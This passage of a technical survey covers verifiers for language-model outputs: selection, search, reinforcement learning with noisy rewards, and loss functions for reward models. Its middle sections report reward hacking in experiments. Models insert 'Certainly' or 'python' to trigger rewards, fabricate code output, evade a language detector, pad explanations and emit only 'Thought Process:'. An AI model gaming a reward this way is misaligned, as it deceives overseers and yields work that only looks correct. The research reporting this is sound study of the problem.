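Average error rates also gave a misleading forecast. Iyengar's model used one set of judge error rates for all GPQA questions and predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine calls with 64 answers, about twice the real gain. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and a model that used each question's own rates predicted 4.6 points.

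### Filtering a single software patch

A verifier can lower the success rate when there is only one output to judge. Iyengar used recorded attempts by a 32-billion-parameter software agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Submitting one unfiltered patch per issue resolved 32.5% of the issues, but submitting it only if that probability was at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%. The filter therefore rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and there was no second patch to replace them.

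The best threshold became stricter as the number of patches grew. Using no filter was best with one patch, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. With two or more patches, submitting the highest-scoring one beat every threshold tested. These comparisons treat submitting no patch and submitting a wrong patch as equally bad. If a wrong patch does more harm than no patch, a filter may be worthwhile even with one patch.

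### Weighting many weak verifiers

Repeated calls to similar judges produce many of the same errors, so another approach is to combine different verifiers and give the better ones more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method called Weaver, using 33 reward models and language-model judges. Some verifiers are far better than others, so a plain average wastes much of their information. Weights learned from the correct labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points, but a system in use would not have those labels.

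Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into an accept-or-reject verdict and discards verifiers that appear unreliable. It also needs an estimate of the base rate p, which comes from a small labelled sample, typically five to ten questions. Let T₁ and F₁ be one verifier's TPR and FPR, and T₂ and F₂ those of another. If their errors are independent among correct outputs and among wrong outputs, then

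share of outputs that both accept = p × T₁ × T₂ + (1 − p) × F₁ × F₂.

Each verifier's acceptance rate equals p × T + (1 − p) × F, which gives another equation. With three or more verifiers, there are at least as many equations as unknown rates, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit them best. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the verifiers' verdicts on each output. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is correct by TPR/FPR, and a rejection multiplies them by FNR/TNR.

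In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Weaver's average was slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, a reasoning model that answered each question once. Running all the verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate their combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and cut the computation for checking answers by more than 99%.

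Weaver's main weakness is its assumption that verifiers err independently. Suppose three verifiers each have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 40%, so one acceptance doubles the odds that an output is correct. Three independent acceptances would multiply the odds by eight, raising a 20% chance to 67%. If the three verifiers always agree, the second and third acceptances add no information, and the real chance is 33%. Shared errors also lead Weaver to overestimate the verifiers' accuracy, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

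Iyengar's results show how much the benefit can vary. Iyengar tested Weaver's published combined score and found it reliable on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Its accuracy on GPQA was about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call and far below the 72.1% in the table. Iyengar's experiment differed from the one in the table by using 646 GPQA questions instead of the smaller Diamond set, answers from the older Llama 3.1 70B, and at most 64 answers per question. Neither study shows which difference matters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explore fitting Weaver separately to groups of questions, sorted by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Any gain from this would be hard to reproduce on new questions, for which the ratio is unknown.

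### Search that discards partial solutions

All the methods above judge complete answers. A verifier that scores partial answers can stop work on bad ones early, but it can also discard the beginning of a correct solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared such a search with plain repeated sampling. At each step, the search generated eight continuations of every partial solution it had kept, scored them all and kept the best. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The verifier was either a process reward model or an outcome value model, which estimated the chance that a partial solution would reach the right answer.

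With one complete solution, search had clearly higher coverage than repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome value model at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

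The next table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on three of MATH's five difficulty levels.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
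| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The loss on hard problems is serious for search, because search should save the most work on them. When the training data left out level 5 altogether, the value model's deficit at that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as promising if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with value models, the verifier had at some step discarded every promising partial solution. This matches the theory that wrongly abandoning a good branch can do more harm than following a bad one. The solutions kept by search can also share early steps, so 32 of them may offer less variety than 32 independent ones.

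The comparison counted only complete solutions and ignored the steps that search discarded, so search used more computation and still lost. Choosing partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, kept a promising one more often. The improvement reached 11.8 percentage points on problems harder than or different from the training data, though Yu and colleagues measured it at individual selection steps, not in final answers. They did not test larger verifiers or more training data, either of which might reduce the losses.

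### Voting among the highest-scoring answers

Best-of-N can fail because of one wrong answer with an unusually high score. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by choosing the answer that would win most often if best-of-N were repeated. Suppose one run of best-of-N picks the correct answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer at most 20% of the time. Choosing the most frequent winner would then always be right.

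Running best-of-N many times would take a lot of compute, so Majority-of-the-Bests reuses one set of N outputs. It draws a group of m outputs at random, allowing repeats, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one. After thousands of draws, it returns the answer it recorded most often. The draws reuse the existing scores, so they require no new calls to the verifier.

The method amounts to a vote in which an output's weight depends on its rank. If r = 1 is the highest-scoring output and there are no ties, the output ranked r wins a group with probability

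((N − r + 1)/N)ᵐ − ((N − r)/N)ᵐ.

With 128 outputs and groups of 11, the top output has 8% of the votes and the highest-scoring quarter has 96%, so one misleading score cannot decide the result and low-scoring outputs have little influence. With groups of 128, the top output would have 63% of the votes, and the method would give the same result as best-of-N. Group sizes near the square root of N worked about as well as sizes chosen separately for each question.

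Rakhsha and colleagues tested 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three generators and two reward models. Majority-of-the-Bests improved on best-of-N in 25 of them. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with 128 outputs for two of these combinations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM reward model | Qwen2.5 3B, GRM reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 51.6% | 64.0% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 66.4% |
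| Vote weighted by score | 62.9% | 67.5% |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | 62.9% | 70.0% |

For the Llama model, most of the gain also came from an ordinary majority vote, and the vote weighted by score did just as well. The new rule added more for the Qwen model. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the new rule did no better than best-of-N for the Qwen model with the same reward model.

The method tolerates scattered scoring errors, but if a wrong answer wins more often than the correct one, the method returns the wrong answer almost every time, while best-of-N would still sometimes be right by luck. It can also do worse than best-of-N when the verifier is good but correct answers are rare, because small groups often don't contain one. It needs short answers that can match exactly, so it does not apply directly to essays or to programs that solve the same task in different ways.

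### Choosing a method from a small labelled sample

No rule in these experiments was best in every setting, so developers need a way to choose. Iyengar proposes a pilot in which the generator tries a set of problems with known answers and the verifier judges the results. SPLIT, a planning method, uses the pilot to estimate the generator's success rate and the verifier's error rates, including how these rates vary between problems. It then chooses the generators, number of samples, number of judge calls or threshold with the highest predicted success for a given budget.

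Iyengar tested SPLIT on recorded data, using half of the problems for the pilot and the other half for evaluation. The pilot usually had 32 samples per problem. In each setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. On MATH, for example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on average, because some budgets were too small for even one of its answers.

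The range for SPLIT slightly overstates its performance because it is based on a suitable version for each setting. On the software issues, a version that used the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.4 points. A version that let the rates vary lost 0.3, and choosing between the two automatically lost 0.6. In several other settings, assuming that errors were independent also led to worse choices. Fixed rules sometimes did as well as SPLIT, but a developer would not know in advance which rule suited the problem.

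Poor forecasts can still produce a good plan, because they only have to rank the options correctly. On contest problems, the largest forecast error among the options averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but the chosen plan fell only 0.2 to 1.2 points short of the best. Stopping at the first accepted program also saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

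A pilot is useful only if its problems and models resemble those in later use. Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest software agents to forecast how many issues a wider pool of agents would solve. Every forecasting method predicted far too few, because the newer agents were much stronger.

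## What happens when accepted outputs train the generator

Developers also train generators on verifiers' verdicts, so a mistaken verdict can change what the model writes later as well as the answer someone receives. Some developers fine-tune the model only on outputs the verifier accepts. Others use each verdict as a reward, so that training makes accepted outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely.

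Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on whether the verifier filters training data or supplies a reward. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own programs, explains why. In a filter, a false positive adds a wrong example to the training data, while a false negative only withholds one of many interchangeable correct ones. In a reward, a false negative pushes the model away from a correct answer. When the verifier rejected a quarter of the correct programs during reward-based training, the model's programs averaged 0.608 on an accurate verifier, compared with 0.696 when the rewards were accurate.

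### Wrong answers in filtered training data

The share of wrong answers in filtered data is 1 minus the verifier's precision, and precision is lower on hard problems. The table shows what a verifier with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% accepts from 1,000 outputs.

| Base rate | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
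| 50% | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 69% |

Hard problems keep proportionally more false positives because they offer few correct outputs to accept and many wrong ones to misjudge.

The way developers collect the data can make this worse. Suppose half the problems have a base rate of 50% and half have 1%. If developers draw the same number of outputs for every problem and keep everything the verifier accepts, 6% of the data is wrong. The share is low because most of the accepted outputs come from the easy problems. If developers instead draw until the verifier accepts one output for each problem, so that every problem is represented equally, 35% of the data is wrong.

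*Mining or Synthesis?* checked this pattern on real mathematics solutions. Problems were grouped by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and human experts reviewed the accepted ones. They judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. One language-model judge found about half as many errors as the experts, and another found about a quarter, so using either to clean the data would leave many wrong solutions in it.

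Extra sampling also did not improve the trained model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer accepted solutions over rejected ones. Drawing 16 solutions per problem instead of two tripled the number of training pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, but average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. The paper attributes this to false positives and to the difficulty of learning from solutions that the model would rarely write, but the comparison does not separate these causes.

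### How random errors weaken a reward

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the generator writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the ones below average less likely.

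Suppose the verifier's errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which is the same as TPR − FPR. At a base rate of p, the average reward is FPR + J × p. Subtracting this leaves J × (1 − p) for a correct answer and −J × p for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. With both error rates at 10%, J is 0.8.

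If J is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and the model has nothing to learn from the verdicts. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *Rate or Fate?* by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts of a test suite. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. The table gives its average accuracy over five training runs per setting.

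| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning, but J does not explain why false positives harmed learning more than false negatives when J was 0.3 for both. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain this. At a base rate of 12.8%, a verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, while one with only false positives accepts about 74%. Rewards that are nearly always zero have a smaller standard deviation, so dividing by it magnifies the learning signal more. With the groups of eight answers used in this experiment, the signal should be about 25% stronger for the verifier with only false negatives.

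By the same calculation, false negatives should do more harm once the base rate exceeds 50%. Rad and colleagues instead connect their result to a formula for late training, but that formula implies the opposite, since it predicts that wrong answers disappear faster when the FNR is zero.

Other experiments have given conflicting results about which error is worse. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with accurate rewards, 47.8% with an FNR of 10% and 46.8% with an FPR of 10%. However, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which false negatives did more damage on GSM8K. A high base rate of correct answers could explain this, because GSM8K questions are easy for many models.

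In the theory of Rad and colleagues, random verifier errors slow learning, but the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier as long as J is positive. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. This assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the final accuracy also depends on J.

Real models vary in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In Hou's GSM8K experiment, random errors did much less harm in training than in selection.

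### Errors that the generator can learn to trigger

Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on similar answers, and a generator can learn to produce those answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and introduced one kind of error at a time into an exact checker. With accurate rewards, the share of problems the models solved rose from about 20% to about 90%.

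| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower, mostly with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct number | Accuracy stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls early |
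| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

When the checker rejected English answers, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both changes avoided the false negatives, so correct answers earned rewards again and learning resumed.

The false positives let models earn rewards without solving the problem. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly. In figures that Gupta and Joshi quote, their accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with accurate rewards. Models rewarded for "python" wrote Python code, made up its output and gave that as the answer, and their accuracy fell to 0.6%.

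Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the trigger are better or worse than the model's other answers to the same problem. If a trigger is common at the start and appears mostly in worse answers, rewarding it trains the model to fail. If it appears mostly in better answers, accuracy rises for a while and then stalls. Rare triggers that appear in worse answers tend to disappear, because the model gets more reward for correct answers.

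Learning stalls because the error rates change during training. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct number, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so J was close to zero and the model had little left to learn from.

A verifier that starts with a lower FPR can even produce a less accurate model. The researchers took the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number and limited it to near misses on one side. This stricter checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because a model that cannot calculate exactly does best by aiming at the correct number when the checker tolerates errors on both sides, but by aiming too high when the checker tolerates only answers that are too high.

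An FPR measured before training is therefore a poor target by itself, because it reflects only the wrong answers the generator writes at that point, and training can make a different kind common.

Models also exploit verifier errors that occur naturally. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a language-model judge accepted answers containing only a lead-in to reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". Not every false positive leads to this. In Zhang's training run on MBPP, the benchmark's weak tests inflated the training reward by about eight percentage points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

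Arunkumar and colleagues looked for measurements that predict the outcome of training better than an error rate. Their models explained access-control decisions by naming the facts behind them, and a program could calculate the true quality of every explanation. One faulty verifier gave credit for naming enough facts but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts, so its reward reached 0.940 while their true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised quality to 0.871.

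Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. These measurements and a short trial run predicted the kind of failure but not its size. Verifiers that scored explanations too high led to padding, while random errors only weakened learning.

Reward can rise during training while accuracy falls. Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct answer. If it accepts half of a model's answers and 20% of those are wrong, 40% of all answers are correct. If training raises the acceptance rate to 70% but half of the accepted answers are now wrong, only 35% of all answers are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can detect this, because the training record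 would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. They also find a feedback loop in which a larger share of wrong answers among the accepted ones makes training push the model harder towards producing more of them.

Detecting the problem therefore requires independent checks of some accepted answers. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly turned stalled training into slow training, but preventing collapse required using it on every other step.

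### Correct answers that earn no reward

False negatives are especially harmful on hard problems. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same reward, so a hard problem is useful only if the verifier accepts at least one answer to it. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 34% chance of containing a correct one. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, as the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues did on the hardest problems, the chance that it accepts at least one correct answer falls to 18%.

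Xu and colleagues saw this early in training. The rule-based checker found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, but when language models relabelled the answers, the figure fell to 35%. Xu and colleagues then trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recheck the answers that the rules rejected. The table compares the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with and without TinyV.

| Benchmark | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
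|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 57.2% to 60.0%, and rechecking added only 6% to the resources needed for training. But most of the improvement for Qwen2.5-7B came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. They also chose training questions on which the rule-based checker had rejected correct answers, so the gain on an ordinary set of questions would probably be smaller.

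A verifier that rejects few correct answers can still be a poor source of rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with language models as verifiers. The 4-billion-parameter verifier accepted most correct programs, but the programs it accepted were wrong more often than those accepted by a 30-billion-parameter verifier. Gupta and Joshi report a best validation score of 0.704 with the smaller verifier and 0.871 with the larger one. Plesner and colleagues caution that they ran each verifier only once, and that the result does not show that false positives are inherently more harmful than false negatives.

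### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers are much more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. Failing a valid test proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass a few tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, published in November 2026, measured this on programs written by Qwen3-4B. Every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 21% to 65% of those that passed, depending on the benchmark.

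The paper's method, NOPO, therefore gives accepted answers no reward and only makes rejected ones less likely. Two limits keep it from pushing too hard:

- The penalty on a rejected answer fades once the model is less likely to write it than the original model was.
- The penalty is proportional to the share of answers in the group that the verifier accepted. If it accepted four of 16, the penalty has a quarter of its full strength, and if it accepted none, the group has no effect.

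The second limit matters because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. If the verifier rejects everything, the model may make new mistakes instead.

With 16 attempts per problem, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average coverage on five benchmarks from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, NOPO's advantage depended on the number of attempts.

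| Coverage on CodeContests | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO was much better with a single attempt, but with 512 attempts it solved fewer problems than the original model. It had concentrated the model on answers that already earned rewards, including wrong ones that passed the tests. NOPO is therefore more promising when a good verifier will select from many outputs than when the generator gets only one attempt.

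The method also needs a verifier whose rejections are reliable and frequent. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 38.5% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected were correct, and NOPO would have trained the model to avoid those correct answers. On olympiad mathematics, where Qwen3-8B checked its own answers, 97% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only 9% of all wrong ones. This was the only one of ten cases in which NOPO did worse than GRPO, and the gap was half a percentage point.

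## Loss functions and training pairs for scoring verifiers

Reward models and process reward models learn to score outputs from examples of correct and wrong ones. Their error rates therefore depend on the examples that developers choose and on the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimise.

### Minimising one error rate under a cap on the other

A developer who worries most about false positives can minimize the FNR while keeping the FPR at or below a cap, α. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, the best rule is to accept the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios until the FPR reaches α.

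For each score band in the earlier example, the table gives the ratio of the band's share of the correct outputs to its share of the wrong ones.

| Score | Share of correct outputs | Share of wrong outputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30% | 8% | 3.75 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Below 0.2 | 2% | 60% | 0.03 |

If the cap is 10%, the verifier can accept the top two bands, for a TPR of 90%. If the cap is 6%, it can accept the top band and a random half of the second, for a TPR of 75%. No other rule that uses only these bands accepts more correct outputs within the same cap.

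The Lagrangian form of the problem replaces the cap with a price, λ, on false positives:

minimise FNR + λ × (FPR − α).

Accepting a band lowers the FNR by the fraction of all correct outputs that fall in the band, and raises the penalty by λ times the fraction of all wrong outputs that do. A band is worth accepting if its likelihood ratio is above λ, so any λ between 3.75 and 30 selects only the top band. A developer can raise λ if the FPR is above the cap and lower it if the FPR is well below it.

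A system can also enforce caps on false-positive and false-negative rates without changing how any verifier is trained. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) sets both caps and chooses which verifier to consult for each answer, trying to stay within the caps while using few resources.

Training cannot minimise the error rates directly, because they are based on counts of errors. If the threshold is 0.5 and a wrong output's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the verifier still accepts the output and the count stays the same. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the model, is therefore zero almost everywhere. Developers instead use a smooth surrogate, a loss that changes gradually with the scores and tends to be low when there are few errors.

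### Cross-entropy and the cost of each error

The usual surrogate is cross-entropy. If the verifier gives an output a probability q of being correct, the loss is −log q when the output is correct and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. For a wrong output, the loss is 0.7 if the verifier gave it a 50% chance of being correct, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so cross-entropy penalizes confident false positives heavily.

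Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, meaning its average is lowest when the verifier's predicted probability q equals the true probability. If 70% of the outputs that look a certain way to the verifier are correct, the best q for them is 70%. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains its verifier with cross-entropy for this reason. On a single problem, ranking outputs by their true probability of being correct gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio, so a verifier that fitted these probabilities perfectly would have the best ROC curve its inputs allow.

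Accurate probabilities also make it easy to account for costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let c_FP be the cost of accepting a wrong output and c_FN the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting an output has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Accepting is cheaper when

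q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the verifier should accept only outputs with more than a 90% chance of being correct. In the example, even the top band is below this threshold, because only 88% of its outputs are correct.

c_FN is smaller when a system can draw again, because rejecting a correct output then loses roughly the compute needed to find another one, instead of the whole value of a correct answer. The threshold should therefore be stricter when further draws take little compute and the generator often succeeds. This fits Iyengar's finding that the best threshold for software patches became stricter as the number of patches grew.

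### What reweighting can and cannot change

Developers often try to build the costs into training by weighting the two halves of the loss. Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss on correct outputs by w_c and the loss on wrong outputs by w_w. If the true probability that an output is correct is r, the weighted loss is lowest at

q = w_c × r / (w_c × r + w_w × (1 − r)).

With w_c = 1 and w_w = 9, outputs with true probabilities of 50%, 90% and 99% get scores of 10%, 50% and 92%. Accepting scores above 50% from this verifier is the same as accepting scores above 90% from one trained without weights. Elkan proves a related theorem on how to change the proportion of negative examples in the training data to get the right decisions for given penalties on errors.

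Since q always rises with r, the weights change every score but not the order of the outputs, so best-of-N selects the same outputs as before. The ROC curve also stays the same, but the verifier moves to a stricter point on it, which lowers the FPR and raises the FNR.

This argument assumes a model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. Lucas Parra and colleagues proved that, for such a model with enough data, the best possible approach is to train without weights and then adjust the threshold. The result no longer holds if the model cannot represent the true probabilities, and weighting may then improve the ranking in the region that matters because the model will fit the heavily weighted examples more closely than the rest.

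A different problem with large neural networks is that loss weights can lose their effect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weighting affected image classifiers early in training, but the effect faded. Weighting also did not correct for imbalanced classes. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on an imbalanced image dataset and again found no difference. Penalising large network weights, which had preserved the effect in another experiment, did not help.

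A network that has fitted every training example has almost no loss on any of them, so multiplying some of the losses by nine changes little. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) cites a proof that, if training continues for long enough, gradient descent reaches the same solution whatever the weights are. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), all such results concern losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy. Developers usually stop training verifiers early, so weights probably do affect them, though mainly by changing the threshold as described above.

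*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes two schemes that choose the weights automatically. Class-balanced loss gives more weight to the rarer label, with a correction for diminishing returns from additional examples. Focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p_t)^γ, where p_t is the probability the verifier assigns to the true label. With γ = 2, a wrong output that the verifier rates 90% likely to be correct keeps 81% of its loss, while one rated 10% likely keeps only 1%. Among wrong outputs, focal loss therefore gives more weight to those the verifier scores higher, whereas a class weight treats them all alike.

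### Pairwise and listwise losses

A lower FPR at the same TPR requires a better ranking, and several losses train the ranking directly. The most common is the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares the score of a correct output, s_c, with that of a wrong one, s_w:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(s_c − s_w))).

The loss is 2.1 if the wrong output scores two points higher, 0.7 if the scores are equal and 0.1 if the correct output scores two points higher. The average loss over all pairs is a smooth stand-in for the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is 1 − AUC.

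The curved shape of the loss matters because, as *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proves, a loss that only rewards a larger average gap between the scores of correct and wrong outputs can fail. Multiplying every score by ten makes this gap ten times larger without changing the order of the outputs, so training could reduce such a loss forever without improving the AUC.

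*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to every pair of one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. Comparing solutions to the same problem prevents the verifier from lowering its loss merely by giving higher scores on easy problems. Problems with only correct or only wrong solutions contribute nothing to training because they provide no such pairs.

Pairwise training has a drawback for verifiers that use a threshold, because the loss depends only on the gaps between scores on the same problem. Adding 5 to every score on one problem leaves the loss unchanged, so a threshold that works on one problem may be too strict or too lenient on another. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which only compares outputs for the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever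 its scores are, but shows that such a model is not necessarily the best source of rewards for training a generator.

Listwise losses consider all the candidates together. A common version first turns the scores s_1 to s_n into shares:

P_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The loss is the cross-entropy between these shares and target shares based on the labels. *MagicSelector* (2026), a system that chooses software tools for AI agents, trains its ranking model first on individual labels and then with this listwise loss.

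The two losses treat badly ranked outputs differently. Suppose a correct answer scores 0 and two wrong answers score 3 and 5. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes both wrong answers down with almost equal force. The listwise loss puts 88% of its downward push on the answer that scored 5 and 12% on the other. Best-of-N would return the answer that scored 5, so the listwise loss concentrates on the mistake that affects the result.

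Ranking losses may work best when the model does not start out ranking poorly. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) argues that direct pairwise training works only if the most badly misranked pairs produce updates that help correct them. An initial period of cross-entropy training helps when the model starts out ranking poorly. It is much less necessary when developers fine-tune a small set of parameters in a pretrained language model, as they often do to make a verifier.

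### Losses for the low-FPR end of the curve

Pairwise losses optimize the area under the whole ROC curve, but selection from many samples depends on the curve's left edge, where the FPR is low. A partial-area loss optimizes only the area up to a maximum FPR, β. Dividing that area by β gives the average TPR over that range.

This measure separates the two verifiers from the earlier section that had the same AUC of 2/3 but very different limits as N grew.

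| Range of FPR | Average TPR, square-root verifier | Average TPR, two-line verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 10% | 21% | 15% |
| 0 to 1% | 6.7% | 1.5% |

Real detectors show similar differences. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) built detectors of harmful requests from the internal activations of 12 language models. Among the detectors with an AUC above 0.96, the TPR at an FPR of 1% varied by up to 34 percentage points. *DACTYL* (2025), which tests detectors of AI-written text, reports partial areas alongside AUC for this reason.

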